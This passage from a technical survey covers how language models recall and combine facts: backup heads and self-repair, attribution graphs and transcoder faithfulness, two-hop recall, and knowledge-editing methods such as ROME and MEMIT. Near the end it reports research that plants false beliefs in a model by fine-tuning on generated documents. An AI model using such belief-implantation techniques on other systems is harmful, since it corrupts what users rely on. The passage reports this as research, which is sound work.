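Language models have backups too, and these can make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of each layer's importance: its direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on another prompt.

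For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer lowered the leading answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. The drop should be at least as large as that contribution, because later layers may also depend on the ablated one. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more than usual. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less after an ablation. For ablations at the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the drop.

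Researchers had suspected that such backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so its backups must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues were unsure whether to attribute the answer to the original layer or the backup, and suggested that Halpern's theory of actual causes, which Meliou and colleagues had adapted for databases, might help.

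Later work found that repair is less regular than the 70% figure might suggest. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the model's prediction.

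Some of this repair comes from rescaling, which doesn't require a backup component with a copy of the missing information. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides its final state by a measure of the state's size. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains, including other evidence for the same answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of the repair.

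### Dormant backups and counterweights

The evidence of backups is stronger in GPT-2 small, on a task that does not require any stored facts. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are normally responsible for much of this prediction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three reduces the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, from a starting value of 2.57. When they also ablated eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from ablating each head individually.

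A backup that is completely inactive in the normal model looks just like an irrelevant head, since removing either one changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on such measurements of the intact model can always tell them apart. Their method instead measures how much the effect of removing a head $u$ grows once the main set of heads, $\mathcal{S}$, is already missing:

$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, given } \mathcal{S} \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed})$$

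Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. The three main heads act much like a contingency set, because removing them can make a backup decisive.

This score ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that this was not just an effect of damaging the model, Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage. The rate fell to about 40%, slightly below chance. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance, so it is less useful when the route to an answer is unknown.

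Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that ablation activates a backup. They asked four models to judge whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers gradually moved these neurons from their normal values to the values they take when the statement has the opposite truth value, instead of switching them off.

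If a later component switched on only when the main signal was lost, its contribution would stay level at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found that it usually changed along a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is the contribution of component $r$ to the correct verdict, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the main neurons. The strength of the main neurons' signal, $\lambda$, runs from 1 (normal) to −1 (opposite). Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that the slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and negative for 52 of those. They call the 52 counterweights because these components oppose the main neurons even in the normal model. Their opposition weakens when the main signal weakens, which can look like repair.

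Their main experiments cover one task and read the answer from a single token, so they don't rule out dormant backups elsewhere. They also tested the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. Seven of the ten heads they could test there followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates repair into several sources and finds a larger role for other components. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, components other than the known suppressing heads supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. That group includes every other head and layer, so counterweights could account for some of the 0.51.

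If the model still answers "Austin" after an experimenter removes the Texas step, that is only weak evidence for another witness. The direct association could explain the answer, but the model could also give it without any second route. A component that had been suppressing "Austin" might have become less active, or rescaling might have strengthened what was left of the original signal.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found compensation when the weights of the important heads were stored less precisely, which damaged the heads without switching them off. Experiments that alter weights may therefore understate a component's role, as experiments that replace activations can.

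### Searching for sufficient components

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but testing every subset of them would take $2^{144}$ runs, more than $10^{43}$. If the network were monotone, removing heads one at a time would be enough to find a minimal witness, as in a database. But the network is not monotone, because adding a counterweight to a sufficient set of heads can remove the answer.

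Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking of the components instead of testing subsets separately. Its name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The ten highest-ranked components form one set, the top 20 form a larger set that contains it, and so on. The training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random number $k$ of components to keep, and a pair of prompts with different answers.
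2. Turn the current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, with higher weights for higher scores.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, but mix each component's output with its output on the second prompt. The lower the weight, the more of the second output goes in.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model is more likely to keep its answer to the first prompt.

The weight for a component with score $s_H$ is

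$$\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k)$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is a number that makes the weights add up to $k$. Since $c_k$ is the same for all components, changing $k$ never changes their order. The weights also make the choice gradual, which allows the training to improve all the scores at once instead of testing components individually.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions in four models. The benchmark measures how well circuits of different sizes preserve the model's preference for the right answer. Their method scored 5.6 on average, and the runner-up scored 1.95. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that many of the circuits favored the right answer much more strongly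 than the full model did. One likely reason is that they left out counterweights.

Arora and colleagues recognise this weakness and add a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit favours the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. Their method's lead was much less clear on this measure. It scored above or just below Integrated Gradients, the kind of score that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, depending on the type of component. When the training was changed to encourage small sets, the method beat Integrated Gradients on compactness but did less well on the benchmark's own score.

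The method finds components that are useful across a whole task, so its ranking does not show which were sufficient for one particular answer. Nested sets also cannot represent alternatives. On the Dallas database, the method would select $d$ first, because it is the only record that is sufficient by itself. Every larger set would then contain $d$, so the other minimal witness, $\{l, c\}$, would never appear as its own set. Finding it would require making $d$ unavailable and searching again, much as Gong and colleagues removed the main heads before looking for their backups.

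## How-provenance and graphs of the model's computation

A list of sufficient sets does not show how a model combined the facts in them. A provenance polynomial shows this for a database query, with a product for records that the query used jointly and a sum for alternative derivations. The nearest counterpart for a language model is the attribution graph, which Ameisen and colleagues build for one prompt at a time. Attribution graphs also involve products and sums, but these do not always represent joint use and alternative derivations.

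### Building an attribution graph

Because single neurons often mix unrelated concepts, Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ lists the activations of the features at layer $k$, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $l$ is

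$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l} a^k$$

where $W^{k \to l}$ holds the vectors that features at layer $k$ write to layer $l$. Training reduces the gap between these estimates and the real outputs. It also applies a sparsity penalty, which keeps most features inactive on any one token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and an average token activated 235 of them.

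The transcoder is too inaccurate to replace the MLPs by itself. When Ameisen and colleagues made this replacement in an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

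The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them. Because the attention weights are frozen, these effects are linear, so the total input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The feature is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

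Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues replace the weights with their absolute values and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. They then multiply the weights along each path between two nodes and add up the products. If $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of rescaled weights, this total influence is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$$

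where the first term covers single edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, such as several features that respond to Texas.

### How much of the computation a graph covers

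An error node has no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output ends either at a token in the prompt or at an error. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence. A node that gets only some of its input from errors therefore receives partial credit.

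The research model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. Errors remain with newer training methods. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the scores averaged 0.617 and 0.902 over 100 prompts with Qwen3-8B, so about 38% of the influence still came from errors.

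The errors also vary by depth. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed the same number of active features in every layer, the transcoder left 5% to 12% of the variation unexplained in the first few layers, but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. An intermediate step such as "Texas" could plausibly occur in those middle layers.

A high replacement score does not guarantee that the replacement model works like the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the score as a measure of reconstruction, separate from whether the whole replacement model predicts the same tokens. It also argues that a perturbation should have the same effect in the replacement as in the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested something similar by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graph's influence values had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects on later features.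 Results were worse when they compared perturbations of the two models over many layers, because small discrepancies accumulated.

### Paths and polynomials

It is possible to state exactly how influence resembles a provenance polynomial. Suppose a much-simplified graph for the Dallas prompt has these invented edges:

| Label | Edge | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | "Dallas" to Texas | 1 |
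| $e_2$ | Texas to "say Austin" | 0.5 |
| $e_3$ | "capital" to "say Austin" | 0.5 |
| $e_4$ | "say Austin" to the output "Austin" | 0.8 |
| $e_5$ | "Dallas" to the output "Austin" | 0.2 |

If each edge were a database record, a query could check whether any path leads from "Dallas" to the output "Austin". The provenance polynomial of the answer would be $e_1 e_2 e_4 + e_5$. Substituting the weights gives $(1 \times 0.5 \times 0.8) + 0.2 = 0.6$, which is the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin". The same calculation for "capital" gives $e_3 e_4 = 0.4$.

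However, this polynomial describes which paths exist, while the polynomial for the Dallas database, $l \cdot c + d$, describes which facts support the answer. The product $l \cdot c$ joins two facts that the first route needs together. The products in an influence calculation instead link successive steps along one path. Texas and "capital" have separate edges into "say Austin", and separate edges add. If the threshold of "say Austin" were 0.4 in the rescaled units, either input would be enough. If it were 0.8, the feature would need both. The influence values would be the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to tell joint premises from alternatives.

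Another difference is that taking absolute values hides whether an edge supports or opposes its target. If "say Austin" received +3 from Texas and −1 from a feature for some other city, the rescaled weights would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the opposing feature would look like a minor source of support. But if the signs were kept, paths worth +2 and −2 would add up to zero, as if there were no path at all. Rescaling also makes each weight depend on the others, so a new edge into a node lowers the weights of all the existing ones, while a record's label stays the same whatever else is in the database.

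A node such as the Texas feature represents Texas, not the fact that Austin is its capital. That fact would have to be in the connections from Texas and "capital" to "Austin", so edges are better candidates for stored facts than nodes. But an edge's weight depends on how active its source is and on where the model attends in that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across all prompts. Many of the strongest linked features that were never active together in their data, so those connections probably had no effect on the model's behaviour.

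Finally, a graph with frozen attention cannot show why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, and it correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer mainly to the letter B in the prompt. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, a step that seems to have affected the answer through attention. Anyone who read the graph as how-provenance could wrongly conclude that the model had only copied a letter.

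### The Dallas experiment

Lindsey and colleagues used this method on the Dallas prompt. In Haiku's attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promote "Austin".

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its main steps in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but largely spared those for saying a capital. Inhibiting the "capital" features did the reverse. The changes in output were also what one would expect if the answer needed both branches:

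| Change to Haiku's activations | What it produced instead of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Inhibit the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Inhibit the features for saying a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | "Sacramento" |

For the last test, they inserted the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. This is the strongest of the three results because neither the prompt nor the inserted features named Sacramento. Haiku had to supply it from its weights, apparently by the same step that normally leads from Texas to Austin. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some required a stronger intervention.

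The size of these effects is weak evidence of how much the Texas route contributed to the original answer, because Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each feature by pushing it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a bigger change than switching it off. They believe a "shortcut" from Dallas to Austin exists alongside the Texas route. It would bypass Texas, so it corresponds to $d$ in the polynomial $l \cdot c + d$.

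The Dallas prompt is a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. Even for these examples, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so a route missing from a graph may still exist in the model.

### Two-step recall in other models

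Models take an intermediate step more often for some kinds of question than for others. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for such steps in LLaMA-2 using 45,595 prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer, Stevie Wonder, is the bridge entity, as Texas is in the Dallas prompt.

To test the first step, they changed the song to one by someone else, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the model's internal state at the end of the description gave "Stevie" a higher probability with the original prompt than with the changed one. At the best layer for each model, this was true for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

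To test the second step, they shifted the model's internal state in the direction that most increased its recall of Stevie Wonder. If the model was using the bridge entity, its output should have become more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so the second step did not improve with model size.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on the same prompt up to 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If the tests succeeded independently of each other, the expected rate would be about 45% ($0.71 \times 0.64 \approx 0.45$), so the combined figure adds little to the two separate results.

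The results differed greatly between types of question, which the averages don't show. Yang and colleagues found strong evidence of both steps for up to 12 of their 52 types. They say the model used the route in more than 80% of cases for these types, but their threshold for the two steps together was 64%, or 80% of 80%. They also note that the route they tested may not be the main one that determined the output.

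Newer models are much better at combining facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* used questions for which a direct association is unlikely, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-fact questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. None of the models did much better than chance when a question required four facts.

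Success also depends on how a model learned the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Ordinary training may be more likely to produce the second, later copy of a fact that two-step recall seems to need.

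Finding the bridge entity in a model's activations does not establish that the model used it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models retrieved the right bridge entity but later layers often failed to use it. Other studies, which *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reviews, found neurons that act as shortcuts by linking the first entity directly to the last. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found a small change to the training data that allowed models to answer new combinations of facts, but its results indicate that GPT-2-style transformers still tended to use shortcuts.

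### Answers that add up

A polynomial suits the Dallas prompt because the routes to the answer have clear steps. Many recalled answers are instead the sum of several contributions. *Summing Up the Facts* identified several mechanisms in factual recall that each favoured the correct answer but were not enough to produce it alone.

Ameisen and colleagues examine how their research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The words "plays" and "sport" lead to features that favour sports in general, including football. The name leads to features related to basketball. Ablating either group of features greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had less effect on the other group, so neither group was simply an intermediate step leading to the other.

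A simple threshold shows what this does to a polynomial. Suppose an answer needs a score of 1.0, and three sources, $a$, $b$ and $c$, contribute 0.6 each. One source is too weak, but any two give 1.2, so the minimal witnesses correspond to

$$ab + ac + bc$$

The product $l \cdot c$ came from a join, but here $ab$ means only that $a$ and $b$ are strong enough together. Neither is a premise for the other, and the model doesn't have to use them in a particular order.

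The expression also describes which sources would have been enough, not what happened in the run. All three sources were active and produced a total of 1.8, so a record of the computation would include them all. An attribution graph shows this more directly, with three edges of 0.6 each. The graph is also more compact when there are many sources. If an answer needed any 10 of 20 equal sources, the polynomial would have 184,756 terms, while the graph would need 20 edges.

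The two accounts can differ on which sources matter. If $c$ contributed 0.3 instead of 0.6, $a$ and $b$ together would still reach 1.0, but $c$ with either of them would reach only 0.9, so the polynomial would be $ab$. In the graph, $c$ would account for a fifth of the total score, but it would be in no minimal witness and its responsibility would be zero. In a real model, the threshold can also change, because the answer has to score higher than other tokens and the same facts may affect those tokens' scores.

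### Facts that help without supporting the answer

In factual priming, recalling one fact makes another easier to retrieve, even though the second does not follow from the first. For example, a model might fail to name the capital of Burkina Faso until it recalls that the country used to be called Upper Volta. The old name does not imply that the capital is Ouagadougou, but recalling it might activate associations that make "Ouagadougou" easier to retrieve.

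Suppose the model can answer only if it recalls both the old name, $p$, and the capital, $c$. The only minimal witness is $\{p, c\}$, and the polynomial is $p \cdot c$. The polynomial correctly shows that the model needed both facts, but it misrepresents how much each one supports the answer. If $p$ had a trust score of 0.5 and $c$ had one of 0.9, the usual calculation would multiply them and give the answer a score of 0.45. But the score should be 0.9, because Ouagadougou would still be the capital even if the model were wrong about the old name.

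A database query can have the same problem if it includes an irrelevant condition, but its author can see the condition and remove it. In a language model, it is hard to tell from activations alone whether one fact supports another or just helps to retrieve it. Replacing $p$ with a different former name could help distinguish the two. If the answer stayed the same, $p$ was probably a cue. Changing the state in a premise such as "Dallas is in Texas", by contrast, should lead to a different capital. The test is imperfect, because a false cue might also change the answer by triggering the wrong memory.

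Text with no relevant facts can also help a model answer, as the filler numbers did for Gemini 3 Pro. A definition of provenance based only on what a model needs to answer would therefore sometimes include text that doesn't support the answer.

### Facts that remove an answer

Inhibition is harder to represent because a provenance polynomial has no subtraction. Haiku has features that favour saying it can't answer a question, and Ameisen and colleagues describe how features for familiar people and things suppress these "can't answer" features. The features for Michael Jordan keep them inactive when a prompt mentions him, but they can become active when the prompt mentions the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin".

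Adding knowledge about a person can remove an answer, which breaks monotonicity, as negation does in a database query. If the model had no information about Jordan, it might say that it didn't know. The empty set would then be a witness for that response, but adding facts about Jordan would remove the response.

Attribution graphs represent negative effects between active features, at least before the weights are replaced by their absolute values. But they normally leave out inactive features, so the graph for the Jordan prompt would not include the "can't answer" features, even though the answer depended on those features being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names. They also suggest looking for features that would become active after a single ablation. This resembles the search for a contingency set, because both look for things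 that matter only after something else is removed.

### Transcoders that skip steps

A graph can be wrong about the model's steps even when its transcoder reproduces the outputs. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a network that computed the absolute value of each number in its input. One input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature just for that input, although the original network processed it like any other.

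The sparsity penalty encouraged this, because one special feature could replace three general ones. Someone studying the transcoder might have concluded that the network had memorised the example. Olah removed the special feature by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the original network did, but some of the other features became slightly less accurate.

A cross-layer transcoder can also remove steps that really took place. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a network whose computation was known in advance. The network had four inputs, each either true or false, and computed

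$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computed the two XORs, and the second layer combined them. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for the two layers recovered the second step, because the second layer's transcoder couldn't use first-layer features to produce its output.

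The scores for attribution graphs would not have revealed this mistake. Perfect reconstruction leaves no errors, so the replacement and completeness scores would both be 1.

The shallow version has an advantage because the penalty mainly discourages active features, and an active feature can write to extra layers cheaply. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together. If a feature writes vectors of equal length to $N$ layers, the joint length is

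$$\lVert (w_1, \ldots, w_N) \rVert = \sqrt{N}\, \lVert w_1 \rVert$$

Writing to nine layers therefore triples this length, while the outputs of nine separate features would total nine times the length. An early feature that writes an answer directly can incur a smaller penalty than a series of features that represent the intermediate steps.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas transcoders for separate layers had fairly even numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the direct contributions to the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder.

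The two methods also gave conflicting explanations of how Gemma recites the word "sell" in a common software licence. The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had memorised the text, while the graph from separate transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence, so the features were not specific to the memorised text. But nobody knows the true computation in Gemma, and some of the steps in the separate transcoders' graph could be artefacts of the method.

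Zhuo and colleagues let their transcoder for Qwen3-8B divide a fixed number of active features among the layers. The third layer received 13.8 on average, more than seemed necessary, while the last layer received only 0.9. This fits the idea that early features do some of the work of later layers. But layer 16 received the most, 14.4, so the transcoder did not move most of the computation to the start of the model.

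Some readers of the Boolean result objected that a single layer could compute the same function, so it might not matter that the transcoder skipped a step. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to explain how the original network reached its answer, and that network used two steps. Another reader argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers answered that two different methods can give the same output for every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do.

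They also proposed penalising a feature separately for each layer it writes to, which would remove the discount. One person who had tried this with Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers, so changing the penalty may not be enough to remove the cause.

The disagreement about whether a skipped step matters is similar to a problem in databases, where rewriting a query can change the how-provenance without changing any answers. But equivalent queries return the same answers on every database, while researchers can check that a transcoder matches the original only on the inputs they test.

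The difference would matter when correcting a fact. If a transcoder replaced the route from Dallas through Texas with a direct link, the polynomial would change from $l \cdot c$ to a single label. Someone reading the graph could then conclude that correcting the capital of Texas would not affect the answer about Dallas, when in the model it might.

In the Dallas experiment, the evidence for the route through Texas, $l \cdot c$, is stronger than the evidence for the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, $d$. Haiku's graph contained the Texas step even though cross-layer transcoders tend to hide intermediate steps, and replacing Texas with California confirmed the step in Haiku itself. A transcoder might create the shortcut by skipping a step, and the swap did not test the shortcut separately.

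## Changing or deleting a stored fact to test what depends on it

Deleting a database record removes every answer whose witnesses all include that record. If the Dallas database also placed the small town of Marfa in Texas but had no direct link from Marfa to Austin, deleting $c$ (Austin is the capital of Texas) would remove "Austin" as the answer for Marfa but not for Dallas.

The matching test for a language model is to change one stored fact, keep the prompts the same and see which conclusions change. Replacing a fact is more informative than deleting it, because the experimenter can predict a specific new answer. If an edit made Lubbock the capital of Texas, a model that uses Texas as an intermediate step should say that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Lubbock. A database with this edit would return both "Lubbock" and "Austin". A model normally gives one answer, so it might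 still say "Austin" even though the route through Texas now favoured "Lubbock". The experimenter should therefore record the probabilities of both.

### How ROME and MEMIT edit a fact

ROME edits a fact by adding a single outer product to one MLP matrix, $W$, which is why people call the edit rank-one, or low-rank. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, write the new matrix as

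$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The key $k_*$ is the input that the matrix receives at the last token of the subject, such as "Texas". The value $v_*$ is an output that leads the model to give the new answer. $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of ordinary text, and it reduces the change along directions that are common among those keys.

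Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and should be close to 0 for unrelated ones. A rewording of the fact therefore retrieves the new answer only if it produces nearly the same key. The formula also suggests that an edit can affect other facts about the same subject, because the key comes from the subject's last token, which often appears before the words that specify the question. After an edit to another fact about Texas, a question about its governor may retrieve the altered value too.

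MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads the change over several MLP layers and can insert many facts at once. Neither MEMIT nor the earlier method finds and erases other copies of the old fact. The localisation experiments also showed that an edit can succeed in a layer that normally contributes little to recall.

### Whether related facts follow an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the further changes that an edit should cause its ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains edits to recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column gives the accuracy of GPT-2 XL after ROME edits, averaged over the three groups:

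| Criterion | Question after the edit | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 26.5% |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | 37.9% |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe | 37.7% |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | 37.6% |

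Two other criteria check that the edit carries over to Prince's full name and that he keeps his existing siblings. Models scored at least 86.8% on full names in every setting.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The relation specificity score would therefore have been 100% without an edit. It was 37.6%, so most of the facts that should have stayed the same had changed.

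When a model's conclusion did not change to match an edited fact, it usually changed in some other way. Among 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA 7B, the model kept its original answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest. A test that treated any change in the answer as a sign of dependence would have counted about four-fifths of these failures as successes.

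Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked much better than ROME, by an average of 29 percentage points on LLaMA. The model could often draw the right conclusion from the new premise, so many of ROME's failures probably came from the edit rather than an inability to reason. But the prompt doesn't change the stored fact, so this method can't replace editing in a test of which conclusions depend on that fact.

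Later editing methods still have this problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied five editing methods to GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed took their new values, while 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same were disturbed. Their own method improves both figures by planning changes to the related facts together with the main edit. This helps keep a model up to date, but it makes the edit a worse test of dependence, because directly editing a conclusion would change it whether or not it depended on the premise.

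Asking the Dallas question after changing the capital of Texas tests Compositionality II, because the prompt names a different subject from the edit. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods, including MEMIT, on 100 edits about popular subjects, and all three scored zero on this criterion. They scored between 26% and 50% on Compositionality I, where the prompt names the edited subject. The zeros could partly reflect how few usable questions remained, but the gap fits the way these edits work. "Texas" is not in the Dallas prompt, so the edit can take effect only if the model itself produces something close to the edited key before the edited layer.

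### Longer chains and the position of the edit

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested chains of two to four facts. In one chain, WALL-E's creator worked for Pixar, which has its headquarters in Emeryville. They changed the creator to James Watt, whose employer was the University of Glasgow, and changed the location of the university's headquarters to Beijing. The model should then have given Beijing as the location of the headquarters of the creator's employer.

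Before editing, GPT-J could recall every individual fact in the original chains but answered only 40.5% of the combined questions, even though Zhong and colleagues gave it credit for answering any of three wordings of a question correctly. After MEMIT edits, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts and answered 7.0% of the combined questions. If about 40% is the most one could expect from this model, the edits achieved roughly a sixth of that. Asking the model to write out its steps raised the score to 11.8% with MEMIT and 19.9% with ROME.

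He and colleagues repeated the test on two-fact questions with ROME edits at different layers of GPT-J:

| Layers edited | Combined question, first fact edited | Combined question, second fact edited | Direct question, second fact edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 79.7% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 28.1% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 91.6% |

Editing the second fact at layer 5 usually changed the model's answer to a direct question about that fact, but almost never changed its answer to a question that required both facts. This pattern supports the idea that the model needs the second fact in a later layer than the first. An auditor who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that the answer to the combined question did not depend on the edited fact.

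Putting the edit in six layers may solve less of the problem than it seems to. When the second fact is edited, the correct answer to the combined question is the word the edit inserted, and He et al. found that edited models tend to give that word regardless of context. When they edited the first fact, the correct answer was a different word, and six copies of the edit did slightly worse than one. Accuracy on neighbouring facts in another benchmark, CounterFact, also fell from 76.3% with one edited layer to 17.0% with six.

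Ordinary training can implant a fact more thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false claims by training it on 40,000 generated documents per claim. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the claim affected its estimates of bakery maintenance costs. AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME, performed poorly on such tests.

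When this training is used to test dependence, a conclusion might change because the documents taught it directly, rather than because it depends on the changed fact. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including its possible implications. Even this training sometimes changed the fact in only some contexts. After learning that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

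### Removing everything that implies a fact

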